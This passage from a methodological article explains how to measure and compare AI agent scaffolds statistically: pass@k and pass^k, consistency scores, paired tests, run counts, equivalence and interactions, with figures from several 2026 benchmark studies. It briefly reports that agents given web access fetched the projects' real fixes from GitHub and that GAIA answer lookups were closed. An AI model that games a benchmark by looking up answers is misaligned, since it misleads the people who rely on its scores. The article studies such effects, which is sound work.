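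A developer who tries ten versions of a prompt on the same tasks and keeps the one with the highest score will typically gain about 2.3 points, even if the wording makes no difference. This can happen without any intention to mislead, but the gain disappears when somebody else runs the agent. A fresh run of the chosen version would reveal the problem, provided the developer reports the new score instead of the old one.

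### Solved once or solved every time

Even a precise pass rate may not measure what a user needs. A programmer with a good test suite can let an agent try to fix a bug five times and keep a version that passes, but a company whose agent issues refunds without supervision needs it to get them right every time.

The programmer's case calls for pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. *PythonSaga* (2024) traces it to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019. Researchers originally generated *k* programs for each problem and checked whether any worked, which gave very noisy results. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, supplied the estimator that most researchers now use. The company's case calls for pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it for customer-service agents in *τ-bench*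 (2024) and found that GPT-4o's pass^8 was below 25% on retail tasks.

Both estimators start with *m* trials of a task, of which *c* succeed, where *m* is at least *k*. Let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten trials of a task, and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. Four of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. Researchers calculate both figures for every task, then average each across tasks.

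Putting an observed pass rate straight into the probability formulas gives estimates that are, on average, too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k. With the observed rate of 60%, the formulas give 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% for pass@3 and 0.6³ = 21.6% for pass^3. If the true rate is 50%, and the observed rate is 40% half the time and 60% the other half, the average of 0.4³ and 0.6³ is 14.0%, but the true pass^3 is 12.5%. The bias shrinks as the number of trials *m* grows, so this method also distorts comparisons between agents with different numbers of trials.

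The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose scaffold A solves every task with a chance of 60%, while scaffold B always solves the same 55% of tasks and never solves the rest:

| Scaffold | Pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| B | 55% | 55% | 55% |

A is better for the programmer, who can use tests to pick out the correct attempt, while B is better for the company, especially once it learns which requests B can't handle and sends those to a person. A leaderboard that published only pass rates would rank A first for both users.

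When *k* = 2, pass@2 is the pass rate *P* plus *W*, and pass^2 is *P* minus *W*. Scaffold A has a pass rate of 60% and a *W* of 0.24, so its pass@2 is 84% and its pass^2 is 36%. Two runs are therefore enough for an initial estimate of reliability.

In real agents, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 seems to depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Its pass rate was 63.5%, so four extra attempts added 12.7 points, about half of what they added in R2E-Gym at temperature 0. The researchers take the narrower gap in nano-agent as a sign that stronger agents work more consistently.

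### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Results from Thinkingbox, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities, show that a higher pass rate doesn't guarantee more consistent work. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and consulting. Each model attempted each task 20 times with the same system prompt and tools, and a simulated user provided information when asked. A trial passes only if the agent makes the right changes to the company's records and no others. In one failed trial, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for edit access. The agent requested it, got an error because the employee already had an account, and never resolved the problem.

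The results for five of the models were:

| Base model | Pass rate | Standard error | Solved at least once in 20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 1.91 | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.63 | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 2.03 | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 1.55 | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 1.56 | 89.3% | 7.5% |

(The last column uses the paper's counts of tasks. Its pass^20 figures mix two methods: the one for Opus 5 is the exact share of tasks, while the others use the shortcut and are up to about five points higher.)

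GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are a real example of the contrast between scaffolds A and B. Their pass rates are less than a point apart, but GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks in every trial and 147 in none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 in every trial and 31 in none. The published standard errors imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.47 for Kimi-K3.

GPT-6 Astra's pass rate has the larger standard error even though its results are more repeatable. Twenty trials per task leave little trial noise, so the standard error mostly reflects differences between tasks, which are larger for GPT-6 Astra. A small standard error therefore doesn't show that an agent is dependable. Treating all 10,140 trials as independent would have given both models a standard error of about 0.5 points, hiding the difference between them.

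For work like this, the column for at least one success in 20 is mostly of theoretical interest, because a user needs some way to recognise the successful attempt. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. In 81% of these trials, the agent had changed at least one record and ended with a normal closing message, so the user had no obvious sign that the work was wrong. The benchmark also restores the database before each attempt, which a company can't do after its agent has sent a refund to the wrong customer.

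Requiring 20 successes out of 20 has a different weakness. Rare faults outside the agent have a large effect on the result. If such a fault spoiled one trial in 100, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only 82% of tasks. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, and the simulated user sometimes makes mistakes too. In an audit, two language models flagged 6.3% of the simulated user's replies for inventing or contradicting important facts, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags. The models flagged 1.7% of replies in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.4% in those with GPT-5.4, so some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency may have come from the simulated user.

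### Princeton's consistency scores

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) score repeatability alone. They run each task several times, calculate its observed pass rate *p* and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, 0.36 if four out of five runs pass, and 0 if exactly half pass. Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the average is 1 − 4*W*, with *W* calculated from the observed pass rates.

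Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists 15 agents tested on GAIA and τ-bench, with outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers ran each task five times, according to *New Paper*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Allowing for the small number of runs, a score of 0.87 means that two runs of the same agent have different outcomes on about 8% of tasks, and a score of 0.55 means about 28%.

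Older Princeton scores aren't comparable, because the researchers have since corrected the formula. The original formula scored a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome, so the average was the share of unanimous tasks. Two older Princeton pages appear to use the original formula. Scores range from 31% to 77% for 13 agents on *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and from 52% to 72% for 12 agents on *Consistency on GAIA*. On the τ-bench page, the agent with the lowest share of unanimous tasks passed 65.4% of trials, while one that passed 32.1% had unanimous results on 69% of tasks. The researchers also found and closed several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers, and these probably affected the older GAIA results.

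This consistency score depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of it. An agent that passes 90% of trials can't score below (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, while one that passes 50% can score zero. An agent can also score well by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker passes 16.7% of trials and has a consistency score of 0.80, higher than most of the others.

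The tracker finds that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes them vary more between runs. But smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail the hard tasks every time. Comparing agents with similar pass rates avoids most of this problem. Three agents on the tracker pass between 49.9% and 52.8% of trials but have consistency scores of 0.67, 0.55 and 0.73, a difference that their accuracy can't explain.

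## Telling a scaffold difference from a rerun

When two scaffolds attempt the same tasks, much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. A bug that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so it lowers both scores and hardly changes the gap between them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with exams. If A scores 50% on this year's exam and B scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that B is better.

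In a paired comparison, researchers subtract scaffold B's average result from scaffold A's on each task. The mean of these differences is the gap between the scaffolds. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

### Why pairing makes reruns worthwhile

Let *D* be the variance, across tasks, of the true difference between the two scaffolds' chances of success. *W*(A) and *W*(B) are their trial variances, as in the previous section. With *N* tasks and *m* runs of each scaffold:

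squared standard error of the gap = *D*/*N* + (*W*(A) + *W*(B))/(*N* × *m*)

This has the same form as the formula for a single score, but *D* replaces the variance in difficulty. *D* is usually much smaller because difficulty that affects both scaffolds equally cancels out.

Suppose both scaffolds resemble the configuration in the earlier worked example, with a pass rate of about 35% on 500 tasks and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the true differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.1. A might then solve one task 50% of the time where B solves it 40% of the time, and do worse than B on another. In squared percentage points, *D*/*N* is 0.2, and the trial noise with one run each is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. The standard errors of the gap are:

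| Runs of each scaffold | Same tasks | Different tasks for each scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |

Ten runs reduce the standard error of the paired gap between two scaffolds by almost two thirds, compared with only a quarter for a single scaffold's score. Without pairing, ten runs of each scaffold estimate the gap no more precisely than one run of each on shared tasks.

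*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds a similar benefit when comparing models on HumanEval's 164 problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many answers lowers this to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

### Counting flips

A flip is a task that passes in one of two runs and fails in the other. With one run of each scaffold, McNemar's test uses only the flips, because tasks that both scaffolds pass or both fail don't help to separate them. If the scaffolds were equally good at every task, each flip would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the chance that, in that case, the flips would split at least as unevenly as they did.

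In the example from the first section, scaffold A passed 310 of 500 tasks and B passed 290. Those totals are compatible with very different numbers of flips:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | Both pass | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 290 | 190 | 0.000002 |
| 40 | 20 | 270 | 170 | 0.013 |
| 70 | 50 | 240 | 140 | 0.08 |
| 210 | 190 | 100 | 0 | 0.34 |

The lead is 20 tasks in every row, but it is convincing only when few tasks flip in the other direction. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.20 for all four rows.

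The p-values in the table come from the exact version of McNemar's test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this version too conservative, meaning that it misses too many real differences. They favour the mid-p version, which gives the observed split only half weight. The mid-p values are about 0.07 for 70 flips against 50 and 0.01 for 40 against 20, so neither conclusion changes.

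Leaderboards often publish only the totals, so readers can't count the flips. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a rule of thumb: for two single runs with similar pass rates near *P*, the standard error of the paired gap is usually close to √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). With a pass rate of 60% on 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points, the same as for 120 flips. A four-point lead is then 1.8 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance. But the rule comes mostly from comparisons of different models. Scaffolds that share a model may produce fewer flips, and the rule would then overstate the standard error.

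*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* objects that a test on two single runs describes only those runs and can't establish that the methods differ. This is stricter than necessary if all the trials are independent, because the flips then already reflect the random variation between trials, and the test allows for it. But the objection is right when something affects a whole run, such as a model update or an overloaded server, because it can skew all 500 trials in the same direction. Repeating the runs on different days is the way to check for such effects.

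### How many runs to plan

A team can work out in advance how many runs it needs. If the tasks are fixed and the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ for both scaffolds, the average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and the gap between the two scaffolds' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

For a p-value under .05, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For the study to detect the true gap, δ, 80% of the time, δ therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

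δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives the number of runs per scaffold:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With a σ of 1.5 points and a true gap of two points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or nine runs. A gap of one point takes 36 runs, because halving the gap quadruples the number. For two scaffolds and 500 tasks, that is 36,000 trials. The 80% is the study's power, the chance of detecting a real gap of the given size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the runs needed for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment:

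| Run-to-run standard deviation | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap | 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs | 1 run |

These numbers apply only to the tasks in the benchmark. The team also has to allow for *D* if it wants to make a claim about new tasks of the same kind. In the worked example, a two-point gap would then take 15 runs instead of nine. No number of runs would give 80% power for a one-point gap, because the choice of 500 tasks alone leaves a standard error of 0.45 points, and 80% power requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, or about 1.25 points.

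The formula also needs a value for σ, which varies between agents and benchmarks. One rerun is enough for a first estimate. If a share *r* of the *N* tasks switches between pass and fail across two runs of the same configuration, σ is about √(*r*/(2*N*)). With 500 tasks, 22% of which switch, this gives 1.5 points. Estimating σ from the spread of total scores is far less precise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that such estimates had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual questions.

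### Several comparisons at once

The more pairs of scaffolds a team compares, the more likely one pair is to look different by chance. With a threshold of .05 and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for three independent comparisons and 46% for 12.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. Researchers multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, never letting a corrected value fall below the one before it. Suppose the result of 40 flips against 20 came from a study of four scaffolds, which make six pairs, and had the smallest p-value of the six. Its corrected p-value would be 6 × 0.013 ≈ 0.08, which is no longer significant. Researchers have to count every comparison they would have been willing to report, including those with uninteresting results.

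### "Not significant" and "equivalent"

A gap that isn't statistically significant may still be large. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a fundamental misinterpretation to read such results as "no difference". There may be no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one. No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter.

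Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. Researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, say five points. One test checks whether the data rule out a lead of five points or more for A, and the other checks the same for B. If the data rule out both, the scaffolds are equivalent to within five points. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* notes that this happens exactly when the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the chosen margins. If each test uses a 5% threshold, this is the 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% on each side.

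With 70 flips against 50, A leads by four points with a 90% interval of roughly 0.4 to 7.6. The gap isn't significant at the .05 level, but equivalence to within five points hasn't been established either, so the result is inconclusive. A gap can also be both significant and negligible. If A led by one point with an interval of 0.5 to 1.5, it would almost certainly be better, but few users would notice the difference.

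### Three scaffolds and their reruns

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether switching scaffolds changes the results more than running the same scaffold again. They tested Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mostly with their default settings, on seven models. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five of them in all three. (Press reports describe an earlier version of the paper, before a second round of runs added two models.)

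They dropped eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because grading them requires a public web service. They split the rest into two sets. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators rated as more than an hour's work, where a scaffold might matter most. The large set has the other 447 tasks. Of these, 445 could be graded, which is enough to measure smaller differences.

During a trial, the agent could reach the model and a local store of software packages but nothing else on the network. Liu and Han introduced this rule after early trials in which agents with web access looked up the answers. In 312 of 439 trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the project's actual fix from GitHub, and in all but two of those it then edited a file. With Claude models, this happened in only four of 445 trials. The DeepSeek and Qwen trials passed 96% of the time when the agent fetched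 a fix and 71% of the time when it never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all the pass rates from these early trials. Because the rule would have stopped OpenCode from downloading its search program on first use, they installed that program in advance.

The numbers of hard tasks passed in each run were:

| Base model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |
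| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 (of 43) and 20 | 17 and 18 | 17 and 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21 and 23 | 22 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22 and 19 | 20 and 18 | 18 and 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |

Each scaffold comes first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for first with the seventh, DeepSeek V4 Flash. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, but all three scaffolds passed 24 tasks in the second. When scores are averaged over the seven models, the largest gap between any two scaffolds is 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals for all three pairwise differences include zero.

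The hard set is too small to show much about a single model. Two runs typically disagree on about six of its 45 tasks. If one scaffold wins all six, the p-value is 0.03, but if the runs disagree on only five tasks and one scaffold wins all five, it is 0.06. At the usual rate of disagreement, a real difference of 13 points would be significant only about half the time.

### As many flips as a rerun

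On the hard set, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. On the large set with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 7% to 8% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed 6% to 8%.

This is weaker evidence of similar performance than it may seem. For any task, the chance of a flip between two scaffolds is the average of their two rerun flip rates plus the squared difference between their chances of success. Because the difference is squared, a moderate one adds few flips. Suppose one scaffold had a 30-point advantage on a third of the tasks and none on the rest. It would lead by ten points overall, but switching scaffolds would flip only three percentage points more tasks than a rerun, which is one or two tasks on the hard set.

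The direction of the flips matters more than their number. In the first round on the large set, switching scaffolds flipped 9% to 16% of tasks, and the only rerun flipped 13%. But one of those switches changed the pass rate by nine points because most of its flips went the same way.

Liu and Han also checked whether each scaffold reliably wins on certain tasks. For the two Qwen models, they looked at hard tasks where two scaffolds' results differed in both runs. The same scaffold won both times in five of the 12 cases, and the winner changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two Qwen models in the same way, the same model won both times in ten of 15 cases. With so few cases, even ten out of 15 could easily be luck.

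The agents' edits support the same conclusion more strongly. For pairs of trials of the same task, Liu and Han divided the number of source files that both agents changed by the number that either changed. This ratio averaged 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for different scaffolds and 0.74 for different models. Most hard tasks need a change to only one file, so even unrelated agents would often edit the same file.

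### Differences of at most 2 to 5 points

For the large set, Liu and Han calculated 90% intervals for every pair of scaffolds with four models. The gaps in percentage points, with the first scaffold's lead shown as positive, were:

| Base model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
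| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Eight of the 12 intervals lie entirely within five points of zero. The other four involve OpenCode with a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.2, so the average difference is within two points. That bound applies only to the average. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B alone, for example, mini-SWE-agent could be more than four points ahead.

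Researchers are supposed to set the margin before seeing the data, based on what would matter in practice. Liu and Han instead tightened theirs from ten points to five after running the large set, because five was about the smallest difference they could reliably detect. The change made the test harder to pass, and readers can compare the published intervals with a margin of their own. For example, only two of the 12 intervals stay within a three-point margin.

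The results for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds. It passed 358 of them in all three and failed 15 in all three, so the gaps between scaffolds come from the other 18. The model passed 93% to 95% of tasks, depending on the scaffold, which leaves little room for a scaffold to help.

### Two exceptions in opposite directions

OpenCode's deficit of eight to nine points with Qwen3.8-27B is the best-supported scaffold effect in the study. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the limit of 32,000 output tokens. On the large set, 34 of its trials ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of those failed. Claude Code had cut-off replies in 52 trials, but it almost always prompted the model to continue, and 69% of those trials passed. If OpenCode's 34 trials had passed at the same rate, it would have passed about 22 more tasks, or five points.

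The follow-up experiments gave less clear results. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which OpenCode had reached the limit and ran each twice with the old limit and twice with one about four times as high. Passing trials rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher limit (p = 0.076). They also added Claude Code's prompt to continue and reran 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed after a cut-off reply or without changing any files. The pass rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

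The 59% illustrates rerun variation, because OpenCode had failed all of these tasks the first time. Replies were also cut off much less often in the new trials, so an unlucky run may partly explain the size of the original deficit. But a separate run of OpenCode without its search program also trailed, by 5.9 and 7.0 points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it. OpenCode's shorter time limit doesn't explain the deficit, since none of its trials on the large set reached that limit.

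With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the hard set, OpenCode was instead the best scaffold. It passed 27 tasks in each run, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. Some of this lead is probably luck, because it is the largest of 21 differences on that set. On the large set, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent was under two points. Still, a user choosing between these two scaffolds would want to know which model they will run.

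### The run that would have misled

A sound test on a single run can still give the wrong impression. In the first run of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the large set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.008 for that gap, or 0.024 after Holm's correction for three pairs. A team with only the second run could have followed every rule in this section and reported that OpenCode was better.

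Over both runs, the gap is 1.8 points with a corrected p-value of 0.16, which doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. The 90% interval of 0.4 to 3.2 points in OpenCode's favour suggests there may be a small real difference, which the second run exaggerated. Gaps large enough to be significant in a single run tend to overstate the true difference, so a team that finds one should expect a smaller gap when it repeats the experiment.

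### What the scaffolds cost

Differences in cost were often larger than differences in pass rate, and they were easier to reproduce. The mean costs per trial are listed below, in yuan except for Claude Opus 5.5. Where there are two figures, the second is from the rerun.

| Base model and task set | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |
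| HY4-Preview, hard | 2.86, 2.42 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, hard | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, large | 0.143 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

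Liu and Han trace these differences to the instructions and tool definitions that the scaffold sends with every model call, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of calls. The instructions and definitions take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code made only slightly more calls than mini-SWE-agent, but each call had about 75,000 input tokens, compared with 46,000 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent made 141 calls per trial, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Its history grew with each call, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions.

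An equal token budget would have produced a very different ranking. On the large set, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed about 83% of tasks in its first run with every scaffold. Liu and Han then counted every trial with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. The pass rates fell to 53.5% for Claude Code, 49.2% for OpenCode and 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent, which matches the order of their typical output. None of the agents had such a limit when they ran, and they might have used fewer tokens if they had.

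The paper's subtitle, "Tokens, mostly", is a fair description of the averages, but it fits some models better than others. Only four models ran on the large set, and with one of them the choice of scaffold changed the score by eight or nine points. Most of the evidence comes from bug fixes in Python projects. Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet tasks and data analysis, but with only one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The scaffolds differed by at most two points on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and on 150 data-analysis questions Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

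### Fifteen tasks, one trial each

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran a much smaller comparison. They used the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, three models and 15 retail tasks, with one trial per task. The scaffolds differ mainly in how the model chooses an action: through structured tool calls, with the help of worked examples, by writing the action as text, or by writing out some reasoning first (ReAct). The numbers of tasks passed out of 15 were:

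| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Worked examples | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Action as text | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o has the largest spread. It solved ten tasks with tool calls and six with ReAct, a gap of 26.7 percentage points. It did better with tool calls on six tasks and better with ReAct on two, so the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With 15 tasks and one trial each, the smallest gap that could be significant is six tasks, or 40 points, and only if no task favors the other scaffold.

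When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool calls and changed nothing else, its score rose from 11 to 13 tasks, or 13.3 percentage points. That is half the largest difference between scaffolds. They acknowledge that this noise is of the same order as the spread between scaffolds, and they present the results as estimates rather than as a test. Yet they conclude that the choice of scaffold changes how the models rank, even though those changes depend on one or two tasks.

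The best evidence that the scaffolds differ is that ReAct came last with all three models, but even this isn't conclusive. If the four scaffolds were equally good, the same one would still come last with all three models about one time in 16.

The two flips in that rerun imply a run-to-run standard deviation of roughly 6.7 points, though two flips give only a very rough estimate. By the formula above, detecting a 13-point gap on these 15 tasks would take about four runs of each scaffold, and detecting a five-point gap would take 28. It would be better to spend the money on more tasks. Running all 115 retail tasks once would have cost about as much as running these 15 eight times, and the result would also have depended less on which tasks were chosen.

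## Whether a result holds for other models and tasks

Repeated runs can establish that scaffold A beats scaffold B with one model on one set of tasks, but someone using a different model or different tasks may find the opposite. When the size or direction of a scaffold's effect depends on the model or the task, the dependence is called an interaction. It is calculated the same way as for Litvak's two prompts, with the model as one of the two factors.

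Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MASEval*, found a large interaction on travel tasks from MACS, a benchmark in which several agents handle business requests together. They built the same team of agents in smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, three software packages for making agents, and left each package's own system prompts and error handling in place. The results for two of these scaffolds, measured by the share of goals achieved, were:

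| Base model | smolagents | LlamaIndex | Lead of smolagents in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 59.5% | +30.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.0% | 74.7% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 71.0% | −11.2 |
| Average | 78.1% | 68.4% | +9.7 |

The average lead of 9.7 points is about right for Gemini, but it understates the lead with Haiku by 21 points. With GPT-5-mini, the same scaffold trails by 11.2 points, so a user who relied on the average would choose the wrong one. The interaction, which is the difference between the leads with Haiku and GPT-5-mini, is 30.9 − (−11.2) = 42.1 points.

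Emde and colleagues read the records to find out why GPT-5-mini did badly. In smolagents, the model has to call a tool at every step, and GPT-5-mini used many of those calls to ask the simulated user for clarification. The benchmark allows five such questions, and further ones return an error message. GPT-5-mini misread this message and repeated the call up to 23 times, rewording the question each time.

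The reversal depends on the tasks as well as the model. On the mortgage tasks from the same benchmark, smolagents beat LlamaIndex by about nine points with both GPT-5-mini and Haiku.

Across six task sets from three benchmarks, the best and worst scaffolds for a given model were 12.4 points apart on average, and the best and worst models in a given scaffold were 14.2 points apart. Emde and colleagues conclude that the choice of scaffold matters about as much as the choice among models of similar ability. They chose three models in the same price range, so a wider choice of models would have changed that comparison. Noise also inflates both figures, because the gap between best and worst can't be negative.

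### Testing for an interaction

It is tempting to infer an interaction when a scaffold difference is statistically significant with one model but not with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* shows why this is unsafe. It has paired results for three models on 642 coding tasks, with one counted trial per task:

| Base model | First and second scaffold | Only first passes | Only second passes | Gap in points (95% interval) | p-value |
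|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent, Pi | 15 | 21 | −0.9 (−2.8 to 0.9) | 0.41 |
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | 15 | 20 | −0.8 (−2.6 to 1.0) | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pi, OpenCode | 12 | 11 | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.6) | 1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent, Pi | 20 | 10 | 1.6 (−0.1 to 3.2) | 0.10 |
| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | 8 | 9 | −0.2 (−1.4 to 1.1) | 1.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Pi, OpenCode | 6 | 17 | −1.7 (−3.2 to −0.3) | 0.03 |
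| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent, Pi | 64 | 27 | 5.8 (2.9 to 8.6) | <0.001 |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | 23 | 34 | −1.7 (−4.0 to 0.6) | 0.18 |
| Inkling | Pi, OpenCode | 18 | 66 | −7.5 (−10.2 to −4.7) | <0.001 |

Pi does significantly worse than OpenCode with Kimi K3, but not with GLM-5.3. To find out whether the gap between the scaffolds really depends on the model, we have to test the difference between the two gaps, which is 1.9 points. Judging by the widths of the intervals, each gap has a standard error of about 0.74. If the gaps are independent, their difference has a standard error of √(0.74² + 0.74²), or about 1.05, so it is 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. The Kimi K3 gap is also no longer significant after Holm's correction for nine comparisons (p = 0.21).

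Inkling's gap between Pi and OpenCode, however, differs from GLM-5.3's by 7.6 points, or almost five standard errors. This is good evidence that Pi suits Inkling worse than it suits GLM-5.3, though the results don't show which part of Pi is responsible.

Interactions need more data than simple gaps because they combine the noise of four averages instead of two. For a fixed set of tasks, the number of runs per configuration becomes:

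*n* = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

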